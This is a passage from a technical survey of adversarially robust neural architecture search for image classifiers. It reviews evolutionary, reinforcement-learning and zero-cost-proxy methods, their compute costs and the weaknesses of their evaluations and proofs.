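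The largest networks of this kind are also hand-designed. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces convolutions with orthogonal layers and shifts of the feature map. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, and every part has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On ImageNet, the paper reports up to 8% higher certified robust accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-limited models at a perturbation size of 1. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated size.

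Repeating one cell, as DARTS does, may work poorly in Lipschitz-constrained networks. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* suggests that stacking more copies of the same block adds less capacity when training tightly controls the Lipschitz constant, and recommends exploring other kinds of layer. A search over Lipschitz-limited operations might therefore work better if it chose different designs at different depths, as RobNet's cell-free variant does.

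## Evolutionary, reinforcement-learning and multi-objective search

Evolutionary and reinforcement-learning searches build complete candidate networks, score them and use the scores to decide what to try next. The score can be anything a program can compute, including accuracy under an attack. A gradient-based search instead needs an objective that varies smoothly with the architecture, so DARTS mixes operations and then rounds the mixture to a discrete architecture.

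### Early searches

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for robust CIFAR-10 networks. They reported that the resulting network was more resistant than earlier networks to black-box attacks and to white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients.

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, used an evolutionary search. They started with 25 random networks and allowed unusual wiring, such as fully connected layers that feed convolutions. A candidate's fitness was its accuracy on clean images plus its accuracy on 2,812 adversarial examples. They had made these examples in advance by attacking four other classifiers, two of them with defences, so they didn't have to attack the candidates during the search.

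The evolved network, which had only ordinary training, misclassified 18% of clean test images and 42% of the stored examples. Two existing searches, adapted to the same objective, found networks that misclassified 75% and 82% of the stored examples. Kotyan and Vargas concluded that the evolved network's robustness rivalled that of adversarially trained networks.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate AutoAttack. The evolutionary result is also weak because every stored example was made to fool a different classifier. A network with a very different architecture may classify those examples correctly and still be easy to attack directly, as ordinarily trained networks usually are.

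### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each generation, it selects parents, varies them to produce offspring, and chooses the next population from both. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this general loop. A typical example is MORAS, from Liu and Jin's *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

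1. **Encode.** A list of numbers describes each architecture. Every node in a cell has two inputs, and each input needs one number for the operation and one for the earlier node it comes from. The code (0, 0), (5, 1) tells a node to add a max pooling of node 0 to a dilated convolution of node 1. With four such nodes per cell, 32 numbers describe the normal and reduction cells.
2. **Recombine.** Two parents produce children whose numbers are blends of their own.
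3. **Mutate.** A few numbers change at random. Changing the 5 above would replace the dilated convolution with another operation.
4. **Evaluate.** Each child gets a short training run and a test of its clean and robust accuracy.
5. **Select.** Parents and children compete, and the better half forms the next generation.

Blending suits this encoding poorly because the operation numbers are only labels, so operation 4 is not meaningfully halfway between operations 3 and 5.

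### Pareto dominance

Selecting the better half requires a way to compare candidates that have two scores each. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take three networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% |
| B | 83% | 53% |
| C | 82% | 51% |

B dominates C because it has higher clean and robust accuracy. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has higher clean accuracy and B has higher robust accuracy. Nothing dominates A or B, so they form the Pareto front.

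MORAS selects candidates with NSGA-II. This algorithm puts the Pareto front in the first rank, the Pareto front of the remaining candidates in the second, and so on. It then fills the next generation in rank order. If only part of a rank fits, it takes the candidates whose scores are farthest from those of their neighbours, which keeps the population varied.

A weighted sum of the two accuracies would produce a single winner, and the weights would have to be fixed before the search. It can also miss reasonable compromises. If C scored 84% and 51.2%, nothing would dominate it, but for any choice of weights, either A or B would have a higher weighted sum.

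### Searching against five attacks

MORAS minimises a candidate's clean error and its error under attack. The second objective covers five attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM (FGSM repeated in small steps), FFGSM (FGSM from a random starting point) and a black-box attack that uses FGSM examples made against another network. To save time, the search picks one attack at random for each candidate. Some attacks cause more errors than others, so Liu and Jin rescale the error $E$ under attack $i$:

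$$f_2 = \frac{E - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the error rates of 18 hand-designed networks under the same attack. If those networks average 60% error with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 56% error scores −1.

The search evolved a population of 30 for 50 generations, producing 1,500 candidates in total. Each was trained for 15 epochs on 10,000 images, using fast adversarial training with a single attack step, and then tested on another 2,000. This budget leaves no evaluations for re-testing survivors, so a candidate that did well by luck, because of the particular attack or test images, can stay in the population for many generations.

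The MORAS search on CIFAR-10 ended with four non-dominated architectures, which Liu and Jin trained on the full training set for 30 epochs. The most robust reached 84.10% clean accuracy and 39.71% accuracy under PGD-7. A search that measured robustness with FGSM alone found networks with at most 37.90% under PGD-7, and a search for clean accuracy alone found one with 36.97%. But another of the four MORAS networks, although non-dominated in the search, scored 83.29% and 36.21% after full training, worse on both measures than the network from the clean-accuracy search.

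The five attacks are not very varied, because all of them follow the sign of a gradient. The BIM results also look wrong. BIM should be a stronger attack than FGSM, but the most robust MORAS network had 74.40% accuracy under seven steps of BIM and only 42.55% under the single step of FGSM.

After 200 epochs with a different fast training method, the chosen MORAS network scored 58.42% under PGD-20, ten points above a ResNet-18 variant trained the same way. This lead may not be real, because the MORAS network's accuracy fell only 1.0 point from FGSM to PGD-20, while the ResNet's fell 7.1. When many attack steps do hardly more damage than one, the attack may have failed to find useful gradients. Liu and Jin did not use AutoAttack, which would have helped to settle this because it includes an attack that needs no gradients.

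### Mixing cheap and expensive estimates

MORAS has to train every candidate, whereas its successor, MORAS-SH, takes weights from one adversarially trained supernet. Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, also reduce testing time by combining two estimates of performance. The low-fidelity estimate measures clean error and FGSM error on 2,000 validation images, and the high-fidelity estimate uses all 10,000.

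The search first runs the slow measurement on 200 architectures and uses the results to train a small model that predicts the average of clean and adversarial error from the architecture alone. Evolution then minimises three objectives: the clean error from the fast measurement, the adversarial error from the fast measurement, and the average error predicted by the model. Every 20 generations, the search runs the slow measurement on ten more candidates and trains the model on those results too. The population size was 100, and each search stopped after three days.

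Even the estimate that takes more compute relies on inherited weights, so although it reduces the error from testing on few images, it can't correct a ranking that weight sharing has distorted.

Liu, Cheng and Jin ran two searches with different predictors, which found 91 and 43 non-dominated candidates. They used the computationally intensive estimate to reduce each set to eight, then trained all 16 networks from scratch with PGD-7. Clean accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.0% and PGD-20 accuracy between 52.0% and 53.1%, so the networks offered little of the range of compromises that Pareto selection is meant to provide.

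The predictor's contribution was also small. The 16 networks from the full method were on average 0.6 points better on clean images and 0.2 points better under PGD-20 than four networks found using only the low-compute estimates. The most robust of the 16 reached 53.1%, close to the 53.4% of a similarly sized network that Ning and colleagues found by multi-shot search. MORAS-SH needed one supernet instead of eight, so its main benefit is that the search takes less computation.

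On SVHN, one MORAS-SH network reached 73.7% accuracy under PGD-20, 14 points above RobNet-free. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% under PGD-100, so the PGD-20 result overstated its robustness, and a stronger attack might lower the figure further.

### RC-NAS: an agent that shrinks a network

In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, trained an agent to shrink a WideResNet, a hand-designed residual network with many channels. They call the original network the teacher and the smaller one the student.

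The teacher has three stages. For each one, the agent decides how much of the depth and width to keep, whether to halve the resolution, and whether to use a block design from earlier work on robust residual networks. Its input describes the teacher's shape and computing cost, and how far the attack shifts the teacher's outputs. The reward for a student within the computing budget is

$$r = C(2-C)\,\frac{A_{student}}{A_{teacher}}$$

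where $A$ is accuracy under attack and $C$ measures how much the agent has compressed the teacher, up to a maximum of 1. A student with $C = 0.5$ that is 10% more accurate than the teacher earns 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825. One with $C = 0.8$ that is 10% less accurate earns 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864, so the reward can favour a smaller network over a more robust one. A penalty for exceeding the budget grows during training.

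The agent first trains on 500 student networks across different datasets, attacks and teachers, then adapts to the target task in about ten rounds. Each of these students trains for only five epochs, and its reward is computed on 256 images. The rewards are therefore noisy, with a standard error of about three percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

Wang and colleagues gave the final students and their teachers the same kind of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

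| Budget (billion FLOPs) | Teacher's parameters | Student's parameters | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.5 million | 18.8 million | 51.66% | 57.66% |
| 10 | 66.5 million | 37.4 million | 51.97% | 58.68% |
| 20 | 128 million | 68.5 million | 52.63% | 59.21% |
| 40 | 267 million | 129 million | 52.80% | 59.98% |

The test probably inflates the gain of six to seven points from a network half the size. Wang and colleagues describe making the adversarial test images by attacking the teacher, then testing the student on the same images. Attacking the student directly would normally reduce its accuracy more.

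Two of their other results fit this explanation, because attacks aimed at the student should produce neither. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the 20-billion-FLOP student scored 22.8% under PGD-20 and 28.6% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should be lower, as it is for the teacher (20.5% under PGD-20 and 16.3% under AutoAttack). On CIFAR-10, raising the PGD bound from 4/255 to 16/255 reduced the smallest student's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

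The gains in clean accuracy, which don't depend on the attack, range from 1.7 points at the smallest budget to 3.7 at the largest. The agent therefore seems to have found better small networks, but it is unclear how much more robust they are.

Wang and colleagues also try to prove that compression improves robustness, but their proof fails. They derive an upper bound on the part of the weights that responds to adversarial perturbations, and argue that this bound is lower for the student than for an uncompressed network. But the student can have a lower bound without having a lower value of the quantity itself.

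### NERO-Net: evolution without adversarial training

MORAS and RC-NAS train every candidate adversarially, which makes it hard to tell how much of a candidate's robustness comes from its architecture. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) isolated the architecture's contribution by giving candidates only ordinary training and then attacking them with FGSM. A stronger attack would reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, so evolution would have no basis for selecting among them.

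In NERO-Net, a candidate network has up to 30 separately designed feature-extraction units, rather than repeats of one cell, and each unit can take input from several earlier ones. In each generation, one parent produces four children by mutation alone. The search starts from NSGA-Net, a network that an earlier evolutionary search found.

Let $C$ be clean accuracy and $A$ the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. The fitness is

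$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

The best network in the search had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, which gives a fitness of 0.798. With $\beta = 4$, the formula favours clean accuracy. At these scores, another point of $C$ raises the fitness about 2.3 times as much as another point of $A$.

Because $A$ counts only images that the network first classifies correctly, a network that puts almost everything in one class can look robust. NERO-Net penalises any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to a single class. It also uses clean accuracy alone as the fitness until the population's average clean accuracy reaches 80%.

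Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates, training each for at most 30 minutes. Valentim and colleagues then trained the best network and NSGA-Net ten times with each training method. The table gives average accuracy over all test images.

| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 37.97% | 44.76% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.89% | 84.08% |
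| Adversarial | AutoAttack | about 40% | 33.96% |

NERO-Net leads by nearly seven points after ordinary training but trails by about six after adversarial training. (The 40% under AutoAttack in the paper's abstract is $A$, which excludes the images NERO-Net misclassifies without an attack.) Even the lead after ordinary training depends on a weak attack, since both networks had almost no accuracy under PGD-20.

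Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better because it is much smaller, with 3.4 million parameters to NERO-Net's 26.7 million. That is possible, but larger networks usually do better after adversarial training, so NERO-Net's worse result is evidence against its architecture.

The result is different for perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5: after adversarial training, NERO-Net kept 71.0% of its correct predictions under the two main attacks in AutoAttack, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net. The search did not optimise for this kind of attack, and with only one evolved architecture, it is hard to say whether the search, the network's size or chance caused the difference.

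### What a population search gets for its budget

The case for population search is strongest when the choices are hard to express as a smooth mixture. NERO-Net can add layers, remove them and connect them across several levels, which the fixed graph of a DARTS supernet doesn't allow. A population search also scores discrete networks directly, so it needs no rounding step. It can pursue several objectives without fixing their relative importance in advance, although this may matter little in practice, since the 16 MORAS-SH networks were nearly identical.

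The main disadvantage is that each candidate provides little information. DARTS can use one batch of images to work out which direction to move every architecture parameter, whereas a population search gets only two or three numbers from each network it evaluates. To get through enough candidates, it has to evaluate each one roughly. MORAS trained each candidate for the equivalent of three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and RC-NAS trained each practice student for five epochs. Using supernet weights avoids this training but brings back the doubts about weight sharing.

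Robustness may also be harder to evolve than clean accuracy. Evolution makes progress when children score much like their parents, so that small improvements can accumulate. Valentim and colleagues observed that small changes to a network affected its adversarial accuracy less predictably than its clean accuracy. If this holds generally, a search for robustness needs more evaluations than a search for clean accuracy to make the same progress. Each evaluation also takes longer because it includes an attack.

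## What the searches cost, and scoring networks without training

Adversarial training accounts for most of the computing time in a robust search. PGD-7 adds seven forward and backward passes to every weight update, so a run of 200 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images computes 80 million gradients instead of 10 million. Training time can grow by more than this eightfold increase. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training with the field's usual settings takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

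Weight sharing reduces the amount of adversarial training per candidate. Zero-cost proxies go further and score candidates that nobody has trained at all.

### Weight sharing in numbers

Guo and colleagues train a finished network for 200 epochs, so training 1,000 candidates separately would take 200,000 epochs. Because the candidates inherited weights from the supernet, they needed only three epochs each, or 3,000 in total, which equals 15 full training runs.

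| Stage | Networks | Epochs | Equivalent full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates without weight sharing | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning the 1,000 candidates | 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 |
| Choosing RobNet-small, -medium and -large | 150 | 450 | 2.25 |
| Choosing RobNet-free after the FSP filter | 68 | 204 | about 1 |

Attacking the candidates to measure their robustness also takes time. An attack that runs for 20 steps on each of 10,000 images computes 200,000 gradients per candidate, a sixth of the 1.2 million that fine-tuning needs.

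The total compute for a search should also include training the supernet, which can take more than the rest of the search. The multi-shot search of Ning and colleagues trains eight supernets for 400 epochs each. Those 3,200 epochs are more than Guo and colleagues used to fine-tune all 1,000 candidates, although some of the eight supernets are narrow and train quickly.

In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called NAS-RobBench-201 without weight sharing. They used PGD-7 to train all 6,466 distinct architectures in a small search space, on three image datasets and with three random seeds. This took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 4,500 GPU-days, even though each network trained for only 50 epochs.

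### Reported search times

Feng and colleagues list the search times of earlier methods. Guo and colleagues had not published a search time for RobNet, so its figure is a lower limit, estimated from the one-shot search on which RobNet is based.

| Search | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| WsrNAS | 4.0 |
| RobNet | more than 3.3 (estimate) |
| DARTS | 1.0 |
| AdvRush | 0.7 |
| RACL | 0.5 |
| NADAR | 0.5 |
| DSRNA | 0.4 |
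| P-DARTS | 0.3 |

The two slowest methods attack the supernet during the search. AdvRush, RACL and DSRNA train it on clean images, so they can be as fast as searches that ignore robustness.

Smaller differences in the list mean little, because the times come from different code and hardware. The list gives 1.0 GPU-day for DARTS, but Liu and colleagues originally reported four. The 0.4 GPU-days listed for DSRNA is presumably for its Jacobian version, since the certified version took ten times as long.

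Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, timed two of the searches on the same graphics card, an RTX 3090. RobNet took 274,062 seconds (3.2 GPU-days), which is close to the estimate in the list. AdvRush took 251,245 seconds (2.9 GPU-days), which is four times its listed figure and only slightly less than RobNet's time.

### What a search time leaves out

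Search times don't include the adversarial training that the chosen network still needs. Wu and colleagues' training runs averaged 1.8 GPU-hours, or 0.077 GPU-days, for 50 epochs on small networks. Training a network of the usual DARTS size for 100 or 200 epochs takes considerably longer.

Once a search is fast, this final training limits how much total time a faster search can save. If the training takes one GPU-day, cutting the search from 0.5 to 0.017 GPU-days makes the search 29 times as fast but reduces the total by only about a third, from 1.5 to about 1.02 GPU-days.

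Search times also exclude tuning. Mok and colleagues ran AdvRush with five penalty strengths and adversarially trained the network from each. Each search took 0.7 GPU-days, so the five took 3.5 GPU-days, not counting the five final training runs. The published network is one of the five. Dong and colleagues varied RACL's settings in the same way. Reusing the published settings avoids this work, but only if those settings also suit the new dataset.

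The figures also exclude unsuccessful attempts, such as the supernet that Ning and colleagues trained with FGSM and the first version of DSARA's joint objective.

### CRoZe: comparing a network with a perturbed copy

A zero-cost proxy is a score computed on an untrained network to predict its performance after training. The weights are still random, but the network's wiring already affects how signals travel forward and gradients travel back. A proxy measures some property of those signals or gradients on a few images. Most proxies are designed to predict clean accuracy.

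Ha and colleagues designed CRoZe to predict robustness. It is based on the idea that a robust network should behave similarly on a clean image and a perturbed one, and it measures that similarity before training, in four steps.

1. Copy the untrained network, and move the copy's weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Use a gradient to make a perturbed version of the image.
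3. Give the clean image to the original network and the perturbed image to the copy, and compute the gradient of the loss for each. Take one training step with each gradient.
4. Compare the two networks layer by layer.

For layer $m$, CRoZe compares the feature maps ($Z_m$), the weights after the training step ($P_m$) and the gradients ($G_m$). All three similarities use the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is

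$$\text{CRoZe} = \sum_{m} Z_m \times P_m \times G_m$$

The similarities are multiplied, so a layer contributes little if its gradients differ a lot, even when its feature maps match closely. Ha and colleagues include gradients because they want the two images to push the weights in similar directions, so that learning from one also helps with the other.

A network can look consistent because it barely reacts to its input, which can also give it a small Lipschitz constant. The sum over layers may also favour networks with more layers, regardless of how consistent each layer is.

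A CRoZe search takes 0.2 GPU-days, according to Feng and colleagues. They object that CRoZe still has to generate adversarial examples and that no theory connects its score with robustness. They designed their own proxy to avoid both problems.

### The score of Feng and colleagues

Their score multiplies two measurements of the untrained network:

$$R = -\,e^{\,t\bar K}\times\left\|\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz^*)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}\right\|$$

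$R$ is never positive, and a score closer to zero predicts a more robust network.

The second factor is the curvature term from AdvRush, computed with the same kind of step of length $h$ in the direction $z^*$, but on random weights.

The first factor uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one image also changes the network's output for another. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$, it is the product of two gradients with respect to the weights:

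$$\Theta(x_i,x_j)=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

If the gradients point the same way, a step that raises the output for one image raises it for the other. If they are perpendicular, a small step on one leaves the other unchanged. For $N$ images, these products fill an $N \times N$ matrix. $\bar K$ is the average of its entries, taken over several layers:

$$\bar K=\frac{1}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_m}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial\theta_m}$$

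Feng and colleagues use $M = 11$ layers and $N = 25$ images, and sample 50 weights from each layer. The constant $t$ balances the two factors.

The search sampled 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS search space, scored each one and kept the one with the highest score. This took 0.017 GPU-days (about 25 minutes, or 1.5 seconds per architecture).

### Where a correlation replaces a proof

The derivation starts from a known result about very wide networks. Let $y$ be the correct outputs, $f_0$ the untrained network and $f_t$ the network after training time $t$. Then

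$$\|y-f_t(x)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda t}\,\|y-f_0(x)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If $\lambda t = 2$, for instance, training reduces the squared error to at most 14% of its initial value. A larger $\lambda$ means faster learning. The result assumes infinite width, because only then does the kernel keep its initial value throughout training.

Feng and colleagues apply the same inequality to adversarial examples $\hat x$:

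$$\|y-f_t(\hat x)\|^2\le e^{-\hat\lambda t}\,\|y-f_0(\hat x)\|^2$$

Here $\hat\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the adversarial examples. The right-hand side could serve as a score, but computing it would require an attack, so they replace both of its parts.

Feng and colleagues substitute the curvature for the initial adversarial loss, using the same theorem by Zhao and colleagues that Mok and colleagues cite for AdvRush. The theorem requires the gradient to line up with the direction of greatest curvature. Feng and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which this alignment was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, where 1 is perfect. This supports the substitution for trained networks, but the score uses untrained ones.

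The other replacement is harder to defend. They replace $-\hat\lambda$ with $+\lambda$, computed from clean images, which reverses the sign. They do this because, in their measurements, $\lambda$ correlated positively with clean accuracy and negatively with adversarial accuracy. They suggest that clean and robust accuracy compete, so a kernel that is good for one is bad for the other.

An appendix offers a proof that $\lambda$ and $\hat\lambda$ move in opposite directions. It writes

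$$\hat\lambda=-\lambda+\text{remainder}$$

and shows that a suitable remainder exists. But a suitable remainder exists for any two numbers, and here it can differ between architectures. If one network has $\lambda = 1$ and $\hat\lambda = 2$, the remainder is 3. If another has $\lambda = 2$ and $\hat\lambda = 4$, the remainder is 6. The equation holds for both, yet $\hat\lambda$ rises with $\lambda$. If anything, one would expect the two to rise together, since an adversarial example differs only slightly from the clean image and the two eigenvalues are equal when the perturbation is zero.

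A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is also a doubtful explanation. Among the networks that Wu and colleagues adversarially trained, the two accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.985 on CIFAR-10, so architectures that did well on one nearly always did well on the other.

A simpler explanation for the observed correlation may be that $\bar K$ doesn't measure the smallest eigenvalue. With two images and two weights, gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give a kernel matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its average entry is 0.5 and its smallest eigenvalue is 1. If both gradients are $(1,0)$, every entry is 1, so the average rises to 1 while the smallest eigenvalue falls to 0. A large $\bar K$ can therefore mean that the network responds to different images in the same way, which would hurt both clean and robust accuracy. In that case, penalising $\bar K$ makes sense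 for a reason other than the kernel inequality.

The score is best treated as an empirical predictor because, although its two components come from theory, the sign of one is based on data.

### How well the score ranks networks

To test the score, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS search space and published the results as Tiny-RobustBench. Kendall's tau between the score and robust accuracy was 0.33, which means the score ranks about two in three pairs of networks correctly, compared with half for guessing. The best of the other proxies they tested, used as its designers intended, reached 0.23.

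Even a weak ranking can be useful when scoring takes so little time. If score and robust accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.5, and the top scorer among 1,000 architectures should be about 1.6 standard deviations more robust than average. To match that on average by random sampling, a researcher would have to train about a dozen architectures adversarially and keep the best. So 25 minutes of scoring could replace those training runs, provided the correlation also holds among the highest scorers.

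MGM, an existing proxy that uses only the kernel average, had a tau of −0.29, so reversing its sign gives 0.29 without any curvature term. The curvature term alone may do about as well, because reducing $t$ to a hundredth of its normal value, which brings the exponential closer to 1, also gave 0.29. With 223 networks, chance alone shifts tau by about 0.045, so it is unclear whether combining the two factors ranks networks better than using either one.

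Feng and colleagues also searched with the sign-reversed kernel average. The resulting network reached 49.07% accuracy under PGD-20, three points below a network found with the full score. This favours the full score, but the comparison includes only one network from each search.

The step length $h$ is much too long for the theory. With $h = 50$, each of the 3,072 pixel values changes by 0.9 if the step is measured separately for each image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost the difference between black and white, whereas the step in AdvRush is close to 8/255. Feng and colleagues tried values of $h$ from 0.5 to 5,000 and got a tau of 0.33 every time, which they take as evidence of stability. The result also suggests that the score doesn't work by measuring local curvature, the property in Zhao's theorem.

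The reported comparison omits two obvious baselines: CRoZe, the earlier proxy designed for robustness, and parameter count, which Ha and colleagues included in their own test on 500 adversarially trained networks. The architectures that Feng and colleagues' score ranks highest contain many convolutions and little pooling, so some of the tau of 0.33 might come from favoring larger networks, which could be selected by parameter count alone.

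The sign of the kernel term was probably chosen after looking at Tiny-RobustBench, which is a concern because the same 223 networks would then have been used both to design the score and to test it. With a tau of −0.29, the sign is unlikely to be due to chance within this search space, but it might differ in another. Building Tiny-RobustBench also took 223 training runs of 105 epochs, equivalent to about 117 runs of 200 epochs. The figure of 0.017 GPU-days excludes this training, although later users don't have to repeat it.

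The results also depend on how the networks were trained. On an existing dataset of networks with ordinary training, tau was 0.38 for very weak attacks with a bound of 0.1/255. It rose to 0.47 for stronger FGSM attacks but fell to around zero for stronger APGD (one of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack) and Square attacks. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks' near-zero accuracy under strong attacks, which leaves few differences in accuracy to rank.

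### The bias against skip connections

Feng and colleagues also looked at the 100 highest-scoring architectures among 1,000 random ones. Most had no skip connections in their normal cells. If each of a cell's eight connections were assigned one of the seven non-zero operations at random, only 29% of cells would have no skip connections.

They acknowledge that the proxy may be wrong here. Skip connections help gradients reach the early layers of a deep network, and networks without them can be hard to train. The score uses only the initial weights, so it cannot detect problems that arise during training.

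The formula may explain why this happens. The score is highest when the kernel average and the curvature are both small, and both shrink when gradients are small. A network whose output never changed would have no gradients and would score zero, the best possible value. Removing skip connections moves a network in that direction if it weakens the gradients.

The search still returned skips despite the bias. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Feng and colleagues show has two in its normal cell, so it isn't typical of the top 100. The score can also help the search avoid some bad choices. When Feng and colleagues added noise to the 3×3 separable convolution, which the search normally selects often, it appeared much less often in the chosen cells across three searches.

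### Comparison with weight sharing

To compare the proxy with weight sharing, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained a supernet for the same search space. They used its weights to evaluate random architectures, then trained the best one from scratch.

| Method | Supernet training (GPU-days) | Search (GPU-days) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing | 6.3 | 2.2 | 84.34% | 50.79% |
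| Zero-cost proxy | 0 | 0.017 | 83.67% | 52.00% |

The proxy used one five-hundredth of the computing time and found a network that was 1.2 points more accurate under PGD-20 and 0.7 points less accurate on clean images. Although the difference in time is far too large to be due to chance, chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy, since each row describes a single network and two plain DARTS networks in the AdvRush experiments differed by 1.6 points.

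Feng and colleagues also ran their search twice to measure how much the results vary. The two networks averaged 82.90% clean accuracy and 51.98% under PGD-20, with standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.02. Those figures fit one network with 83.67% and 52.00%, the numbers in the table, and another with 82.13% and 51.96%, so the table seems to show the better of the two runs. Their headline network, with 52.75% under PGD-20, lies outside this range, so it must come from at least a third search. They explain that researchers in this field conventionally report their best architecture.

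With its other network, the proxy would still lead weight sharing by 1.2 points under PGD-20 but would trail by 2.2 points on clean images. Feng and colleagues combine the two accuracies using the harmonic mean, which is 64.14 for the proxy and 63.40 for weight sharing. With the other network, the proxy would score 63.65, a lead of only 0.25.

Feng and colleagues also used the score as the reward in NASNet, a reinforcement-learning search that originally took 2,000 GPU-days to find architectures for clean accuracy. With the score, the search took 0.027 GPU-days and found a network with 87.35% clean accuracy and 53.23% accuracy under PGD-20. Both figures are higher than those of the networks they found by random sampling in the DARTS search space, but they again come from a single network.

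The ablation shows that weight sharing can be a poor use of eight GPU-days. It doesn't show how much the score contributes, because it doesn't include a random architecture, which takes no search time.

### TRNAS

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced *TRNAS*, another search that scores untrained networks. Their proxy, R-Score, combines what they call linear activation capability and feature consistency. Feature consistency is also one of the three comparisons in CRoZe. A selection step then keeps candidates that are compact and, according to R-Score, robust.

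The search takes 0.02 GPU-days in a space of about $10^{20}$ networks, so it can score only a tiny fraction of them. Even at a thousand networks a second, it would score fewer than two million, or about one in 60 trillion.

Yang and colleagues report that TRNAS outperforms earlier robust searches under white-box and black-box attacks. Selecting networks by R-Score tends to favor convolutions over pooling, which increases the number of parameters. Requiring compact networks is therefore a useful precaution, because a search could otherwise raise its score simply by making the network larger.

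TRNAS and the search by Feng and colleagues each take less than half an hour. Final training therefore takes up nearly all of the total time, and ranking the candidate networks accurately matters much more than making the search even faster.

### A kernel theorem for adversarial training

Wu and colleagues prove a result that connects the kernel with robustness more directly. It bounds the share of new images that an adversarially trained network misclassifies under attack. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

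$$\text{robust error}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,y^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}y}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of training images, and $y$ is the list of their labels, each 1 or −1. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights.

$\tilde K$ is a kernel matrix for training images perturbed twice. The attacker perturbs each image within the allowed limit, then perturbs the result again. The corresponding bound on clean error uses a kernel matrix for images perturbed once. Wu and colleagues also cover training on a mixture of clean and adversarial losses, for which both matrices become weighted combinations of several kernels.

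The expression $y^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}y$ measures how well the kernel fits the labels, with lower values meaning a better fit. Take two images, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. The expression is 1.33 if they have the same label and 4 if they have opposite labels, because training on one image then pushes the output for the other in the wrong direction. A good architecture has a kernel that gives high values to pairs of images from the same class.

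The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Every image, clean or perturbed, is a vector of length 1.
- The activation functions have bounded Lipschitz constants, as ReLU does.
- The initial weights are random and normally distributed, and the layers are wider than a threshold that depends on the amount of data, the depth and the size of the perturbation, among other things.
- Training takes one step per image, with a prescribed step size, and returns the weights from a randomly chosen step.
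- The network is a chain of fully connected or convolutional layers that classifies images into two classes. The search may choose the activation functions, which layers have skip connections, and the filter size.

The DARTS search space doesn't fit these assumptions because it includes pooling, separable convolutions and cells with several parallel paths. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, which can't fully explain how networks succeed in practice.

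Proxies usually simplify such a bound by replacing the label expression with a limit that depends only on the smallest eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda$ of the matrix:

$$y^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}y\le\frac{N}{\tilde\lambda}$$

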